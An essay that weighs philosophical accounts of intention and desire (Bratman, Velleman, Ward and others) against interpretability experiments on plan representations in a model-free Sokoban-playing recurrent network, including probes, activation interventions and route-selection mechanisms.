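# Do learned plan representations in game-playing networks realize intentions or desires?

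## What is the difference between intending something and wanting it?

Philosophers and psychologists use intentions and desires, among other states of mind, to explain what people do. Someone in a café wants both tea and coffee. There is nothing wrong with having both desires, even though she has time for only one cup. When she decides on tea, she forms an intention she lacked before. She may still want coffee, and can fall back on that desire if the tea has run out.

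Intentions and desires are both what philosophers call pro-attitudes, states of mind that favour some outcome or action. A person can weigh her desire for an outcome against her other desires, and it can persist after being outweighed. An intention settles what she will do. A customer who intends to order tea has stopped comparing drinks, and she will not start again unless something reopens the question, such as an empty tea tin.

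Philosophers developed this distinction for people, but it also arises for some recent findings about machines. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an artificial neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and found patterns of activity that represent pushes the network has yet to make. Researchers have also found representations of later moves in a network that plays chess. These patterns, or plan features, are clearly related to the moves to come, but it is less clear how. A plan feature might encode a route the network has settled on, a route it merely favours, the outcome at the end of the route, or some mixture of these. Bush and colleagues frame their question as one about planning, so any answer in terms of intention and desire has to be inferred from the experiments.

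### What an intention does

Much of the current picture of intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An older approach began with action and explained intention in terms of desire and belief. On this approach, when a man raises his arm to signal for a cab, his intention is just his desire for a cab and his belief that raising his arm will get him one, standing in the right relation to the movement of his arm. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), began instead with intentions about the future and asked what role they play. Other philosophers hold rival views. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends a reduction of intention to desire and belief, and others hold that an intention is, or at least involves, a belief about what one is going to do.

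Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of waiting until the moment of action and doing whatever looks best then. First, people are not "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time and effort, and both may be short when the moment comes, so it helps to decide beforehand and keep to the decision. Second, people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. If a traveller has settled on flying home on Sunday, his wife can plan to meet him, which she could not do if he were still undecided.

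The same journey shows how intentions guide reasoning and action. The traveller intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing prices. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His desires guide this choice, but his intentions have already limited the options. If he decides on a cab at six, he sets about taking one when he sees that it is six o'clock, and in the meantime he does not keep reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday.

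Bratman thus gives intentions four roles: they control conduct, resist reconsideration, prompt reasoning about means, and rule out options that conflict with them. Desires are not constrained in this way. In an earlier paper, *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) remarks that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, without being irrational, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

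A person can intend to do one thing without wanting it more than the alternatives, so an intention is not just the strongest desire. If the café customer wants tea and coffee equally, she can still decide on one. Bratman points out that people do sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that look equally attractive to them.

If another of Bratman's examples is right, a state can guide an agent towards a target from moment to moment without being an intention to hit it. A player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and he knows this. Trying for both is still sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one. Each target guides one of his hands. But if he intended to hit each of them, he would have two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed, and he does not seem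 to be making that mistake. Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit either target, and intends only something like giving each game a try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records the complaint that this multiplies intention-like states, and the alternative view that the player does intend to hit both targets because the demand for consistency can sometimes be overridden.

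Intentions resist reconsideration, but they are not irrevocable. In one of Bratman's cases, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and arrives to find the tickets more expensive than expected, though still affordable. If she would choose the theatre again on reconsidering, her reasons are enough to hold the plan in place, and the earlier decision adds nothing. But suppose she would switch to the concert, and the gain would be too small to justify the effort of replanning the evening. Then it is reasonable for her to go into the theatre without reconsidering. The earlier decision makes a difference of its own only in this kind of case.

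Bratman adds that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention. They rely on habits and on mechanisms that detect problems, because regularly stopping to ask would overwhelm them. So an agent's intentions could persist without reflection, which matters for something as simple as a game-playing network. People may also have other sources of stability. The Brains Blog's *The will* suggests that an intention is itself a "cold" state, without feeling, but that someone who recalls it may then want to carry it out because she values being steadfast.

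### What a desire does

*Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also uses tea as its stock example. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make herself some. If she can't do so right away, she will feel the urge to, find the thought of tea pleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes the state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be ready to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Janet, who desires a yellow mango, is ready to go to the fridge, go to the shop, or ask a friend. Her desire is for the mango and doesn't specify how she will get it. She may do none of these things, because she wants something else more.

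Desires also vary in strength. On the usual definition, the stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on if she could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. Acting on the stronger desire does not make the weaker one go away. A man who gets up to make breakfast can still want to laze in bed.

Other theories tie desire to pleasure, to what appears good, or to attention. According to the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On that theory, a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, which many people will find hard to accept. On holistic theories, a state counts as a desire if it has enough of the usual features. The features in Janet's case fit the action-based and holistic theories best. Someone who thinks a desire is fundamentally a disposition to pleasure will need more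 evidence than a game-playing network's moves could provide.

People desire both ends (the outcomes they aim at) and means (the steps that serve those outcomes). The traveller may want a cab only because he wants to catch his flight. Philosophers call such a desire instrumental. So even if a state is directed at a step rather than an outcome, it may be a desire and not an intention.

### How people tell them apart

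In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) propose that ordinary people distinguish intentions from desires by the state's content, its role in reasoning, and the person's commitment.

People can want anything, but they mostly intend only their own actions. In a sample of newspaper and magazine sentences, the content of verbs such as "intend" and "decide" referred back to the agent 98 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for verbs such as "want" and "hope". People also tend to reason from desires to intentions. When students read that Carl had a reason to look generous, "so he ___ to make a large charity donation", 97 per cent filled the gap with an intention verb. When they also read, later in the sentence, that he knew little about charities, only 43 per cent did.

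Commitment is the closest to settling on an action. Malle and Knobe describe a diner who has settled on a hamburger over pizza and who orders without deliberating again when the waiter comes. They also varied the signs of commitment in a sentence about a woman moving to Europe. When she had already given notice, 84 per cent of students chose an intention verb. The share fell to 41 per cent when she was moving "next year", and to 15 per cent when she would go "some day", as a childhood dream.

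These figures describe how people use the concepts of intention and desire. Malle and Knobe set aside the question of what the states themselves are, so their results cannot show that a network has either. The results do suggest that Bratman's idea of settling is part of how ordinary people understand intention. The rule that people can intend only actions is less certain, since some philosophers reject it.

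### Roles and realizers

Whether a pattern of numbers could be an intention depends on what makes any state an intention. According to functionalism, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), what a mental state does in the system makes it the kind of state it is, whatever its internal make-up. In a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. This pattern of causes and effects is the state's functional role, and the state that plays the role in a particular creature is the realizer. In humans, the realizer of pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres, and in an imaginary android it would be something else.

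Functionalists disagree about whether "pain" names a functional role or the thing that fills it. This matters little for plan features, because either way the experiments have to show that the feature fills the role. It matters more to specify the role in some detail. Critics of functionalism object that a loose enough description will fit things with no mind at all, and their standard example is the economy of Bolivia.

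Functionalism allows one state to fill two roles, so a single state could be both a desire and an intention. There is particular reason to expect this overlap, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense of being moved towards it. When the café customer decides on tea, her brain need not build a second state alongside her desire for tea. The state that inclined her towards tea may simply take on further effects, such as ruling out coffee and sending her to look for the waiter. Equally, the two roles could belong to separate states, or several states could jointly fill one role.

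### Looking inside a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers describing, for example, a game board, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs numbers that determine a move. The number a unit produces on a given occasion is its activation. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how strongly each unit affects the next. In the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied, each of three layers has 32 activations for every square of the board.

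Nobody can read these numbers by eye, so researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read one piece of information out of the activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes to say, for a given square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The simplest of these probes had only 160 adjustable numbers, 32 for each answer. A small probe is less likely to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. As a check, the researchers also trained similar probes on the bare board instead of the activations, and these did far worse.

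Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the network. A barometer carries information about tomorrow's rain, but moving its needle won't change the weather. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing some activations or weights, letting the computation continue, and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

Networks of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The network acts and receives a numerical reward when things go well, for instance when a box reaches its place. Training then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Many such systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward a state, or an action in a state, will bring.

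Some game-playing programs contain an explicit model of the game, which they use to try out moves before making one. MuZero, for example, runs a search procedure over a model of its environment. A model-free network has no such component. If it looks ahead at all, it does so through mechanisms that emerged in training rather than by design, so the claim that such a network plans needed evidence from its internals.

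Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. These conditions don't require the agent to settle on a plan, so it could meet them all while only leaning towards one. The word "plan" is also ambiguous, as Bratman pointed out. It can mean an abstract structure, such as a sequence of moves, or the state of having a plan. Bush and colleagues use the first sense, defining plans as sequences of possible future actions. Plans in this sense can exist without anyone having adopted them, like the sequences of moves in a chess book.

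### The rules of Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, provided the square beyond is free. The player cannot push two boxes at once or pull a box. The version that Bush and colleagues used has an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets.

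Because the player cannot pull boxes, some mistakes are permanent. If a box is in a corner with walls above it and to its left, the player cannot push it down or right, because the walls occupy the squares where the player would need to stand. Unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. A box can also block the way to another box that still needs moving. On boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no one knows a method that is fast in every case.

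The game suits the question about intention and desire fairly well. Its end, getting all the boxes onto targets, is easy to distinguish from the means, which are pushes. Several routes usually lead to the same end. Some pushes can't be undone, so an agent that switches back and forth between two routes can ruin both.

### Tests for an intention and for a desire

Bratman's account of intention and philosophers' accounts of desire yield a set of tests. Each test describes part of a functional role, first in the café example and then as it might appear in a network.

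| Test | In the café | In a game-playing network |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention:** the content is a course of action | She will order tea | The feature represents moves or pushes |
| It controls action | She orders tea when the waiter comes | Changing the feature changes the moves to match |
| It excludes rivals | Coffee is no longer under consideration | Features for incompatible pushes do not stay active together |
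| It persists | A slightly cheaper drink on the menu does not start her deliberating again | The feature holds when a slightly better route opens up |
| It constrains further planning | She asks for a teapot and ignores the list of coffees | The rest of the route forms around it |
| **Desire:** the content is an outcome | That she has coffee | The feature represents a box on a target, however it gets there |
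| It has a strength | She wants coffee more than water | Its level helps decide which option wins |
| It survives being outweighed | She still wants coffee while drinking tea | The losing option stays represented and can win later |
| It supports many different means | She could order coffee, make it or ask a friend for it | If one route is blocked, the same feature favours another |

Some of these tests distinguish intentions from desires less well than they may seem to. Desires also move people to act, so a feature that controls the network's moves could be either. A feature that represents an action could also be either, unless we set aside instrumental desires, which are desires to do something as a means to an end. Every activation has a size, but this isn't necessarily the strength of a desire. A large activation might mean that the network strongly favours a push, or only that the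 push is easy to predict. The size would count as the strength of a desire only if it affected which of several competing options the network chose.

Excluding rival plans and persisting over time are stronger evidence of intention, since a desire need not do either. But persistence can mislead, as the theatre case shows. A network that recalculated its whole route at every move would keep producing the same route for as long as the board favoured it, and from outside this would look like resolve. To distinguish resolve from repeated recalculation, researchers would have to put the network in a position where a fresh calculation favours another route, and see whether it keeps to the old one.

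## Do the plan features in the Sokoban network steer its moves or only forecast them?

Intentions control what people do, and so do desires when nothing outweighs them. If the plan features in the Sokoban network only forecast its moves and had no influence on them, it would be hard to call the features intentions or desires. Bush and colleagues, and a second group at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested for this influence by changing the features and watching what the network did.

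### How the network chooses a move

Both groups used the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) design, which Guez et al. (2019) introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Guez et al. wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure, so they kept the design general and left any planning to be learned through ordinary reinforcement learning.

A ConvLSTM combines an LSTM with a convolutional layer. An LSTM is a network layer that carries numbers in memory from one round of computation to the next, and training determines which numbers it keeps and which it overwrites. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every square of a grid, so a ConvLSTM's memory has the layout of the game board. In the Sokoban networks, the weights cover only a square and its eight neighbours, so information mostly travels across the board one square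 at a time.

To choose a move, the network first converts the board into a grid of numbers. Three ConvLSTM layers then run in turn, each combining this grid with the output of the layer before it and its own memory. The third layer's output goes back to the first, and all three layers run again. Each run through the three layers is called a tick, and the network performs three ticks before each move, for a total of nine computations in sequence. A final stage turns the contents of the third layer into a score for each of the four possible moves and an estimate of future reward. After the move, the network receives the new board, but its layers keep their memory, so it can carry a partly finished route over to the next move.

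Each layer outputs its hidden state, which has 32 activations for each square of the board. Taking the same activation at every square gives a channel, which is like a single-colour map of the board with varying brightness. The three layers have 96 channels in total. Guez et al. label such networks by their numbers of layers and ticks, so this one is DRC(3,3).

### Why researchers suspected that it plans

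Guez et al. looked for planning in the network's behaviour by measuring how well it coped with unfamiliar levels, how much data it needed, and whether it could use extra time to think. On these measures, it had many of the characteristics they expected of a planner. It also outperformed other model-free networks whose designs favoured planning more strongly.

The use of thinking time is the most suggestive of the three. Researchers give the network this time by showing it the same board repeatedly before any of its moves take effect. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their own DRC network six thinking steps, which raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The board does not change during these steps, so the improvement has to come from further computation.

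Bush and colleagues agreed that this looked like planning, but they examined the activations because a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behavior.

The two groups trained separate networks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps and gave it the board in symbolic form, as seven numbers for each square. FAR.AI trained its network for two billion steps and gave it the board as a tiny colour image. Both networks had three layers and three ticks and learned from the same large collection of levels. The groups were not wholly independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all the papers. Still, a result found in both networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. A percentage measured in one network, however, may not hold in the other.

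### Reading moves in advance

Bush and colleagues probed for the direction in which the network would push a box off each square, which they call box push direction. They also probed for whether the character would step onto each square later in the game and, if so, from which side, which they call agent approach direction. The correct answers depend on the rest of the game, so the researchers could fill them in only after it had ended. The answers also change during the game, because once a box has left a square, the answer for that square becomes the direction of the next push from it, or "never" if there isn't one.

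The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on another 1,000. Most squares have no pushes, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The probes were therefore scored with macro F1, which gives each of the five possible answers equal weight, however rare it is.

The comparison with probes trained on the bare board also shows that the network's activations at a square already contain the information a probe needs about that square. When the researchers let the probes see a three-by-three patch instead of a single square, the probes reading the board improved a great deal, but those reading the activations hardly improved in any of the three layers.

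At FAR.AI, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how far ahead a probe could identify the network's box moves. They tested it on hard levels and excluded the first five steps of each game, when the plan was still forming. The probe identified at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an ordinary training level takes 30 steps.

### The forecast objection

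Despite these results, the features could still only forecast the network's moves, as a barometer forecasts the weather without influencing it. The researchers trained the probes on what the network went on to do, and the features would match that whether they were a plan or only a prediction.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between steering and forecasting with a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if a list says butter and the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in his shopping if the list is his, and in the list if it is the detective's. A detective who knew the man well could even write his list in advance, so finding a plan in the network with a probe does not show whether the plan steers the moves or only forecasts them.

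Training could lead the network to forecast its own moves even if it chooses them in some other way. Besides choosing moves, the network has to estimate future reward, which depends on how long it will take to finish the level, and a forecast of its moves would help with that. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, think the network probably does make this estimate by counting the squares on its planned paths.

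Some language models contain information that researchers can read out but the models don't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked models from three families to complete rhyming couplets. At the line break, probes could often identify the word that would end the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63 per cent of completions switched to the new rhyme. In the largest models of the other two families, almost none did, although the probes had worked well there. These models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

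A negative result of this kind can be hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded plans from a language model that was guiding an agent to a goal, then replaced activations at one layer with activations from a run where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's next action did not change in any of 456 trials. Perhaps the model does not use the information, or perhaps the other layers still carried enough of the original information to produce the original action.

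### Changing the plan features

Interventions test the forecast objection directly. Altering the detective's list does nothing to the shopping, but altering the shopper's list does.

Bush and colleagues used the probes' weights to change the network's activations. To predict whether a box will move left from a square, a probe multiplies each of the square's 32 activations by a weight and adds up the results. This gives a score of *w·g*, where *g* is the list of activations and *w* is the list of weights for "left". The researchers replaced *g* with *g + w*. This raises the score by *w·w*, which is always positive, so the activations now look more like those of a square from which a box will move left.

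The researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. In one set, the character has to walk to the part of the board that contains the boxes. In the other, three boxes are next to their targets and the fourth can reach its target by either route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. They added the probe weights for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction of the long route at its start. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with weights of similar size from untrained, random probes.

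| Layer changed | Character takes long route (%) | Same, random probes (%) | Box takes long route (%) | Same, random probes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random probes did better than one might expect, though their results varied widely from one probe to another. Only two routes are available, so any disturbance that spoils the short one may leave the network with the long one. The margin over the random probes therefore matters more than the raw success rate. That margin is modest for boxes in the first layer and large elsewhere. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan that the probes read out also switched to the long route, so the network did not take that route merely by chance.

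These are simple, handmade levels, and the researchers renewed the "never" signal at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, changing the direction at a single square in each of 24,000 positions from standard difficult levels. Their method was also gentler. It added only enough of the probe's weights to raise the score for the new direction to a fixed level, and it set the scores for the other directions to zero.

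The box probe changed the network's behaviour as intended 49.3 per cent of the time. The network tended not to follow the altered direction if the push would get the box stuck, for instance against a wall it would later have to leave, and many of the failures were of this kind. So the researchers also tried all three alternative directions at each position and counted a success if any of them worked. By this best-case measure, the success rate was 82.5 per cent. The box features evidently influence the pushes but don't fully determine them, because other information in the network can prevent a push in the altered direction.

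The probe for the character's movements did much worse, at 7.1 per cent on average and 20.7 per cent at best. This seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success rates above 90 per cent for the character's route. The difference may arise because, according to the later FAR.AI paper, the features for the character's movement matter only when it is walking freely. While it is pushing a box, the features for the box's movement determine the next step. FAR.AI tested many positions of both kinds, whereas in Bush and colleagues' levels the character was walking towards the boxes when it reached the fork. The two groups also defined the concept differently, one by the side from which the character enters a square and the other by the direction in which it leaves.

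The 2024 experiments also found information that comes close to merely forecasting the network's moves. A probe for which box the network would move next had an F1 score of 74.2, slightly above the 72.3 of the probe for the character's movements. But intervening with the box probe changed the network's behaviour as intended only 5.5 per cent of the time, or 15.1 per cent at best. The forecast objection may well hold for some of the information in the Sokoban network, but not for the box features.

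*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) partly checks the work of Bush and colleagues, though Chung was an author of both papers. Du and Chung gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 findings. Du and Chung report no new finding about planning in the network. The agents did best at showing that the activations contain future moves and less well at changing the network's behaviour through those activations, so the paper supports the probing results more than the claim that the features steer.

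### From a planned path to the next move

A successful intervention shows that changing the plan features changes the network's moves, but not how it does so. Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of this mechanism in 2025. Instead of training probes, they inspected all 96 channels of the FAR.AI network and found that many have a simple meaning on their own. One channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the network will push a box to the right. They call these path channels, and identified 20 for the movement of boxes, 10 for the movement of the character, and 29 that mix several directions.

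Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps further off. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Until the first box has passed, the second push appears only in a long-term channel, because the active short-term channel for the first push suppresses the short-term channel for the second. When the first push is over, the suppression ends and the second push appears in its short-term channel. A forecast would also have to distinguish the two pushes, so the separation alone doesn't show that the channels steer the moves. But the handover makes each push available to the network's move-selecting machinery at about the time it is due.

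The researchers then traced how a path becomes a move:

1. The channels for the character's movement copy the path of the box, shifted by one square, because the character has to stand behind the box to push it. They also work out a path from the character to the box.
2. Four further channels, one for each direction, pick out the part of this path at the character's current square. The researchers call them grid next-action channels.
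3. Another four, the pooled next-action channels, spread the chosen direction over the whole board.
4. The final stage reads these four channels and produces the move.

To test this account, the researchers altered the channels at 10,000 positions and counted how often the network switched to a move they had chosen in advance.

| What the researchers altered | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7 |
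| Grid next-action channels | 98.9 |
| Channels for box and character together | 88.1 |
| Channels for box movement | 86.3 |
| Channels for character movement | 53.2 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5 |
| Probe for character movement | 20.7 |

The figures for the probes are the best cases from 2024; the averages were 49.3 and 7.1 per cent. Compared with those best cases, the channels are only a little better than the probe for box movement but much better for the character's movement. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the earlier probes had found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes drew partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That seems too strong for the box probe, which changed the network's moves in most of the best-case trials, but fairer for the character probe.

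In another experiment, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. Doing this at every step to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and the loss was still 41.3 per cent. If the path channels served only to estimate future reward, erasing this information should have done little harm to the network's play.

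### What the interventions leave open

The experiments answer the objection that the box features only forecast moves. Changing these features changes the pushes, erasing them ruins many games, and researchers can trace the connection from path to move. The evidence is strongest for moves that are about to happen. The scores in the second table record only whether the next move changed. Bush and colleagues redirected whole routes, but they had to keep intervening to do it. An 86 per cent success rate therefore doesn't show that a feature representing a push 40 steps away controls that push to the same degree.

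The interventions do not rule out that the features are also forecasts. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network estimates its future reward from the path channels. If so, the same activations serve as a prediction for that estimate and help choose the moves. Similarly, someone who writes "dentist, 3 p.m." in a shared diary both tells her colleagues where she will be and reminds herself to go.

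An experiment by Bush and colleagues suggests that the box features do not start out as predictions. When they gave the network boards with no character, it still formed routes from boxes to targets. Nothing could have pushed those boxes, so an accurate forecast would have been that no box would ever move. Training had included no such boards, and a forecasting mechanism might go wrong on them. But the way the routes form also suggests that they are not predictions. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network extends paths square by square from the boxes and the targets until they meet or reach an obstacle. This looks more like working out where a box could go than predicting the player's habits.

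### When does a state that steers represent anything?

A state can shape what a system does without representing anything. A thermostat switch controls a boiler, for example, but few people would say that it has a plan. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) calls a state directive if it shapes what a system does, and descriptive if it carries information about the world. A state can be both. She argues that a directive state represents an outcome only if it makes a specific contribution to that outcome and could bring it about through different behaviours.

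One of Ward's examples is the intention to get the last ingredient for dinner. A cook with this intention might go to the shop, to a neighbour or into the garden, depending on the time of day and how much money she has. The intention explains why she gets the ingredient in all these different circumstances. By contrast, a nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract can do so in only one way. Ward calls a state like that a trigger. We can explain what it does as plain cause and effect, and saying that the cell represents a command adds nothing.

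By this standard, the channels that control the network's moves most reliably are triggers, not representations. For example, activity in the pooled next-action channel for "up" makes the character step up whatever the board looks like.

The box channels are more promising. Suppose the channel for pushing right is active at a square on the far side of the board. To push the box right, the character has to reach the square to the left of the box. Depending on where it starts, it may have to walk around a wall or straight across open floor, and the network's channels for the character's movement compute that path separately. So one active square could lead to many different sequences of steps that end in the same push. Ward requires only that the state could work through different behaviours. The contribution is also specific, since activity in the channel for another direction tends to produce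 a push in that direction. A direct test would hold the box feature fixed, move the character or block its path, and check whether the same push followed.

The weak point in Ward's proposal, which she discusses, is that almost any behaviour can be divided into smaller ones. A heart beating 80 times a minute could count as doing something different from one beating 90 times a minute, which would give the heart two ways of moving blood and qualify it as a representation. One reply she suggests is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that responds to the state treats them differently. She leaves open whether this can work in general, but it gives a fairly clear answer in Sokoban, because the network has only four moves and its final stage distinguishes exactly those.

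Theories in a tradition that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis treat directive content in almost the opposite way. On these theories, a signal is more of a command the more tightly it is tied to one response, so the next-action channels would be the clearest commands in the network. Ward replies that these theories assume the signal represents something and address only what kind of content it has, while she addresses the prior question of whether it represents anything at all. The box channels retain some directive content on either view, though they would be less purely directive on Lewis's.

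Ward counts both desires and intentions as directive representations, so meeting her condition would show that the box features are directive, but not whether they are more like desires or intentions.

### When a forecast is an intention

Some philosophers think an intention is a special kind of forecast, although this section has so far contrasted the two. David Velleman holds that to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it, where the belief helps to make itself true. He argues that it does so because people want to know what they are doing. A man who suddenly forgets where he is walking will stop until he remembers. Once he expects to go to the bank, he can keep track of what he is doing by going there. In Kieran Setiya's simpler version, the belief moves the person to act without a further desire for self-knowledge.

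The view that intending is a way of believing is attractive because it easily explains how people usually know what they are about to do without having to observe themselves. It also explains why conflicting intentions are irrational. If the café customer with time for one drink intended to have tea and also intended to have coffee, she would believe two things that she knows cannot both be true.

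Bratman disagrees. He points out that a man who cycles home on automatic pilot may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way without believing that he will, because he knows how often he forgets. Bratman also doubts that rules for belief can explain why intentions should be consistent. People can be mistaken about what they intend, so someone's beliefs about her future actions could be consistent while her intentions conflict. On his account, intentions have to be consistent because people use them to plan and coordinate.

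If Velleman or Setiya is right, a plan feature in the Sokoban network can predict the network's moves and still be an intention, provided it also helps bring them about. The interventions indicate that the box features do. Setiya's view fits the network better than Velleman's, since nothing in these experiments suggests a desire for self-knowledge. But Setiya's view still requires the feature to be a belief, and a belief about what one will do ought to respond to evidence about it. The box features seem to respond mainly to boxes, targets and walls. Bratman's view doesn't require any such belief. It requires the feature to play the part of a plan, which includes keeping the network on course.

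Anscombe's question about where the mistake lies could help distinguish a plan from a forecast. Researchers can alter the next-action channels to make the character step off the path that the network has marked out. If the character then walks back and makes the push that the box feature still represents, it is natural to treat the step as the error and the feature as a plan. If the feature fades and the network carries on from the character's new position, the feature looks more like a forecast that the step has made out of date, or a preference too weak to survive a small change in circumstances.

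## Does the Sokoban network settle on a route or only lean towards one?

A preference for a route could steer the network's moves just as a decision could, but a decision also rules out the alternatives and keeps them ruled out unless something reopens the question. Research on the Sokoban network provides fairly good evidence that it rules out alternatives. The network starts with fragments of several routes, usually reduces them to one for each box, and carries the result over from move to move. Nobody has yet measured how much better another route must be before the network abandons its current one.

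### How a route forms

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues used the network's weights to trace how it forms routes. The weights that read the board image activate path channels at a few squares next to each box and each target, so short pieces of route appear at both ends in the first ticks.

Other weights lengthen these pieces. If the channel for pushing right is active at one square, they activate the same channel at the next square to the right, because that is where the push would put the box. A mirror-image set extends pieces backward from the targets. Each computation adds about one square, but the three layers and three ticks together can add several squares per move. Another set makes corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The corner weights are weaker than the straight ones, so a route normally turns only when it cannot continue straight.

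Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative activation, which stops a route from running through a wall or past its target. The weights that lengthen a route also spread negative activation along it, so when a route reaches a dead end, the negative values travel back square by square and erase it. Another route can then form.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this backtracking on a 20-by-20 level. Working backward from the target, the network reached a square where the route could continue straight or turn. The weights for continuing straight are stronger, so the network extended the route straight to a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative activation then spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the original fork. The other branch became active there and met the part of the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the activation at the second wall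 positive, the network did not abandon the first branch and drew a route straight through the wall.

They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, at moments when part of a route was fading next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive stopped the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term path channels, which cover moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. The researchers note that negative values in the short-term channels also have other sources, including competition between directions.

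Backtracking of this kind is part of deciding. A café customer who thinks of coffee, remembers that the machine is broken and considers tea instead has not abandoned an intention, because she had not formed one yet. The harder case for the network is a board on which two routes work.

### Two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target by two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the path channels at the start, and at the box's own square the channels for "down" were only slightly more active than those for "right". Over the next two steps, the "down" activity grew and the "right" activity faded, until only the route that began with "down" was left. In 2024 the group had reported no evidence that the network ever represented several plans at the same time, but this level provided some.

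The lead grows because of the weights that connect the short-term path channels. At each square, every direction strengthens itself and weakens the other three. A direction that is ahead weakens the others more than they weaken it, which puts it further ahead. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

An invented example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50. At each tick, each value becomes 1.5 times its old value minus half the other's old value, kept between 0 and 1.

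| Tick (invented figures) | Down | Right | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The lead doubles at every tick until the values reach their limits. At the start, an extra 0.03 for "right" would have reversed the result. After tick 6, "right" would need more than 0.5 extra at a single tick to rise above zero. A system like this can therefore make an early lead harder to reverse later. The real network's calculation is more complicated, and it also receives the board again at every tick, so its early leads may be much easier to reverse than in this example.

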